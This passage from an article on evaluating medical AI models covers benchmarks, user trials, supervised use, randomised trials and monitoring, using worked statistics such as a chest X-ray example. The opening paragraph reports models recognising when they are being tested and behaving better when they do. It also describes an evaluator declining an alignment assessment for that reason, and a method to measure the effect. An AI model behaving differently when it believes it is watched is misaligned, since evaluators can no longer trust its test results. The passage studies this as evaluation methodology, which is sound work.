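These results justify concern about safety tests of particular models, but they don't show that most benchmark scores are inflated. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. That decision was reasonable for a test of how the model tends to behave. Recognising the test matters less when measuring ability, because it doesn't make a collapsed lung easier to find on an X-ray. It could still affect whether the model guesses or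 requests a better image.

An evaluator can measure the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested by presenting the same items once as an exam and once as an ordinary request, with the untidy wording and irrelevant details of real use. If the model recognises 85% of the exam items as a test and behaves correctly 2 percentage points more often when it does, its score rises by 1.7 points. The ordinary version may be harder for other reasons, so lower accuracy on it doesn't prove that the model recognised the exam. OpenAI has also tried taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, models still judged conversations first written by Claude as less test-like than those first written by GPT or Gemini.

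### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks still have some use. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, and in Kearns's data they did so even after allowing for model size. A good result on one test is therefore some evidence about performance on others, though it is much weaker evidence about how people will use the model.

Benchmarks can also agree with evidence from practice. In a *Nature Medicine* comparison, general models did better than clinical tools both on benchmarks and in physicians' ratings of responses to real queries, although the physicians in a later study by Feng and colleagues preferred a clinical tool. The rheumatology trial supports the benchmarks in a different way, since the students could hardly have gained 45 points by using a model that couldn't identify the diagnoses.

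Benchmarks are most dependable for ruling models out. If a model misses 40% of collapsed lungs on clear scans, there is little point in paying radiologists to try it. A model that passes is worth trying with users, but its score does little to predict how that trial will turn out.

### From benchmark to monitoring

Trials with users cost less than many evaluators assume. Bean and colleagues paid participants about £2,900 in total, not counting recruitment and model fees or the work of seven doctors. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on whether models should ask clarifying questions, paid 188 people £3 each for about 17 minutes, or £564 plus small bonuses. Writing 600 expert items at MicroVQA's pace would take at least 300 hours, which would cost far more in most professions.

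Trials with professionals need fewer people if each works both with and without the model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each answered six cases, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. This design removes most of the effect of differences in skill between doctors. The analysis should compare the assigned conditions, because doctors who choose to consult a model may differ from those who don't, or may consult it on harder cases.

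The next step is real use under supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. With no such stops in 98 conversations, the Wilson interval for the true stop rate extends to 3.8%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients benefited.

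A randomised trial in ordinary care can show that, but it is a much larger undertaking. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* compared 4,693 patient visits with a model's help and 4,654 without. The model cost $0.04 per patient, or less than $200, so nearly all the expense of such a trial is for staff, consent and follow-up. The researchers grouped visits by the clinician in charge and randomised the 103 groups, and visits to the same clinician tend to have similar results. If the correlation within groups were 0.02, for example, the 9,347 visits would provide only as much information as about 3,300 independent ones.

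Logs collected after release can cover far more people. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker over 28 weeks. Users could choose between a questionnaire and a conversation with a language model, so differences between the two groups may arise because different kinds of people chose each option. The logs recorded what people intended to do next, which may differ from what they did.

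| Step | What it costs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Hundreds of expert hours to write, little to rerun | Everything that depends on users |
| Trial with scripted cases | Often a few thousand pounds for members of the public, more for professionals | The behaviour of people who are really ill or under pressure |
| Supervised use | An expert's time for every case | Rare harms, and benefits if there is no comparison group |
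| Randomised trial in practice | Months of work by staff, with thousands of cases | Rare harms, and changes in later versions of the model |
| Monitoring | Continuous logging and review | Failures that nobody reports, and what would have happened without the model |

For the chest X-ray tool, the order of the steps matters because collapsed lungs are rare. Suppose radiologists miss 15% of them without the tool and 10% with it. A trial would need about 680 collapsed lungs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 30 cases per 1,000 scans, it would need about 45,000 scans in total. A much cheaper trial could test whether radiologists use the tool's advice well by having them read a selected set of 200 positive and 200 negative scans, with and without the tool. The larger trial makes sense only if they use the advice well in the smaller one.

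Once the tool is in use, the department can track how often it flags a scan. The earlier illustrative model would flag about 77 of every 1,000 scans. If that rose to 120, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and staff should check for a new X-ray machine or an unannounced change to the model. Staff should also rerun the original benchmark on any new version before using it, which takes little work because the items and answer key already exist.

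However, alarm rates don't reveal missed cases. The model misses 5% of collapsed lungs, so a random sample of 200 scans without an alarm has only about a 28% chance of including a missed case. It is more efficient to find patients who were later diagnosed and check what the tool reported on their earlier scans. This requires patients' later records, which the hospital has but the model's developer usually doesn't.
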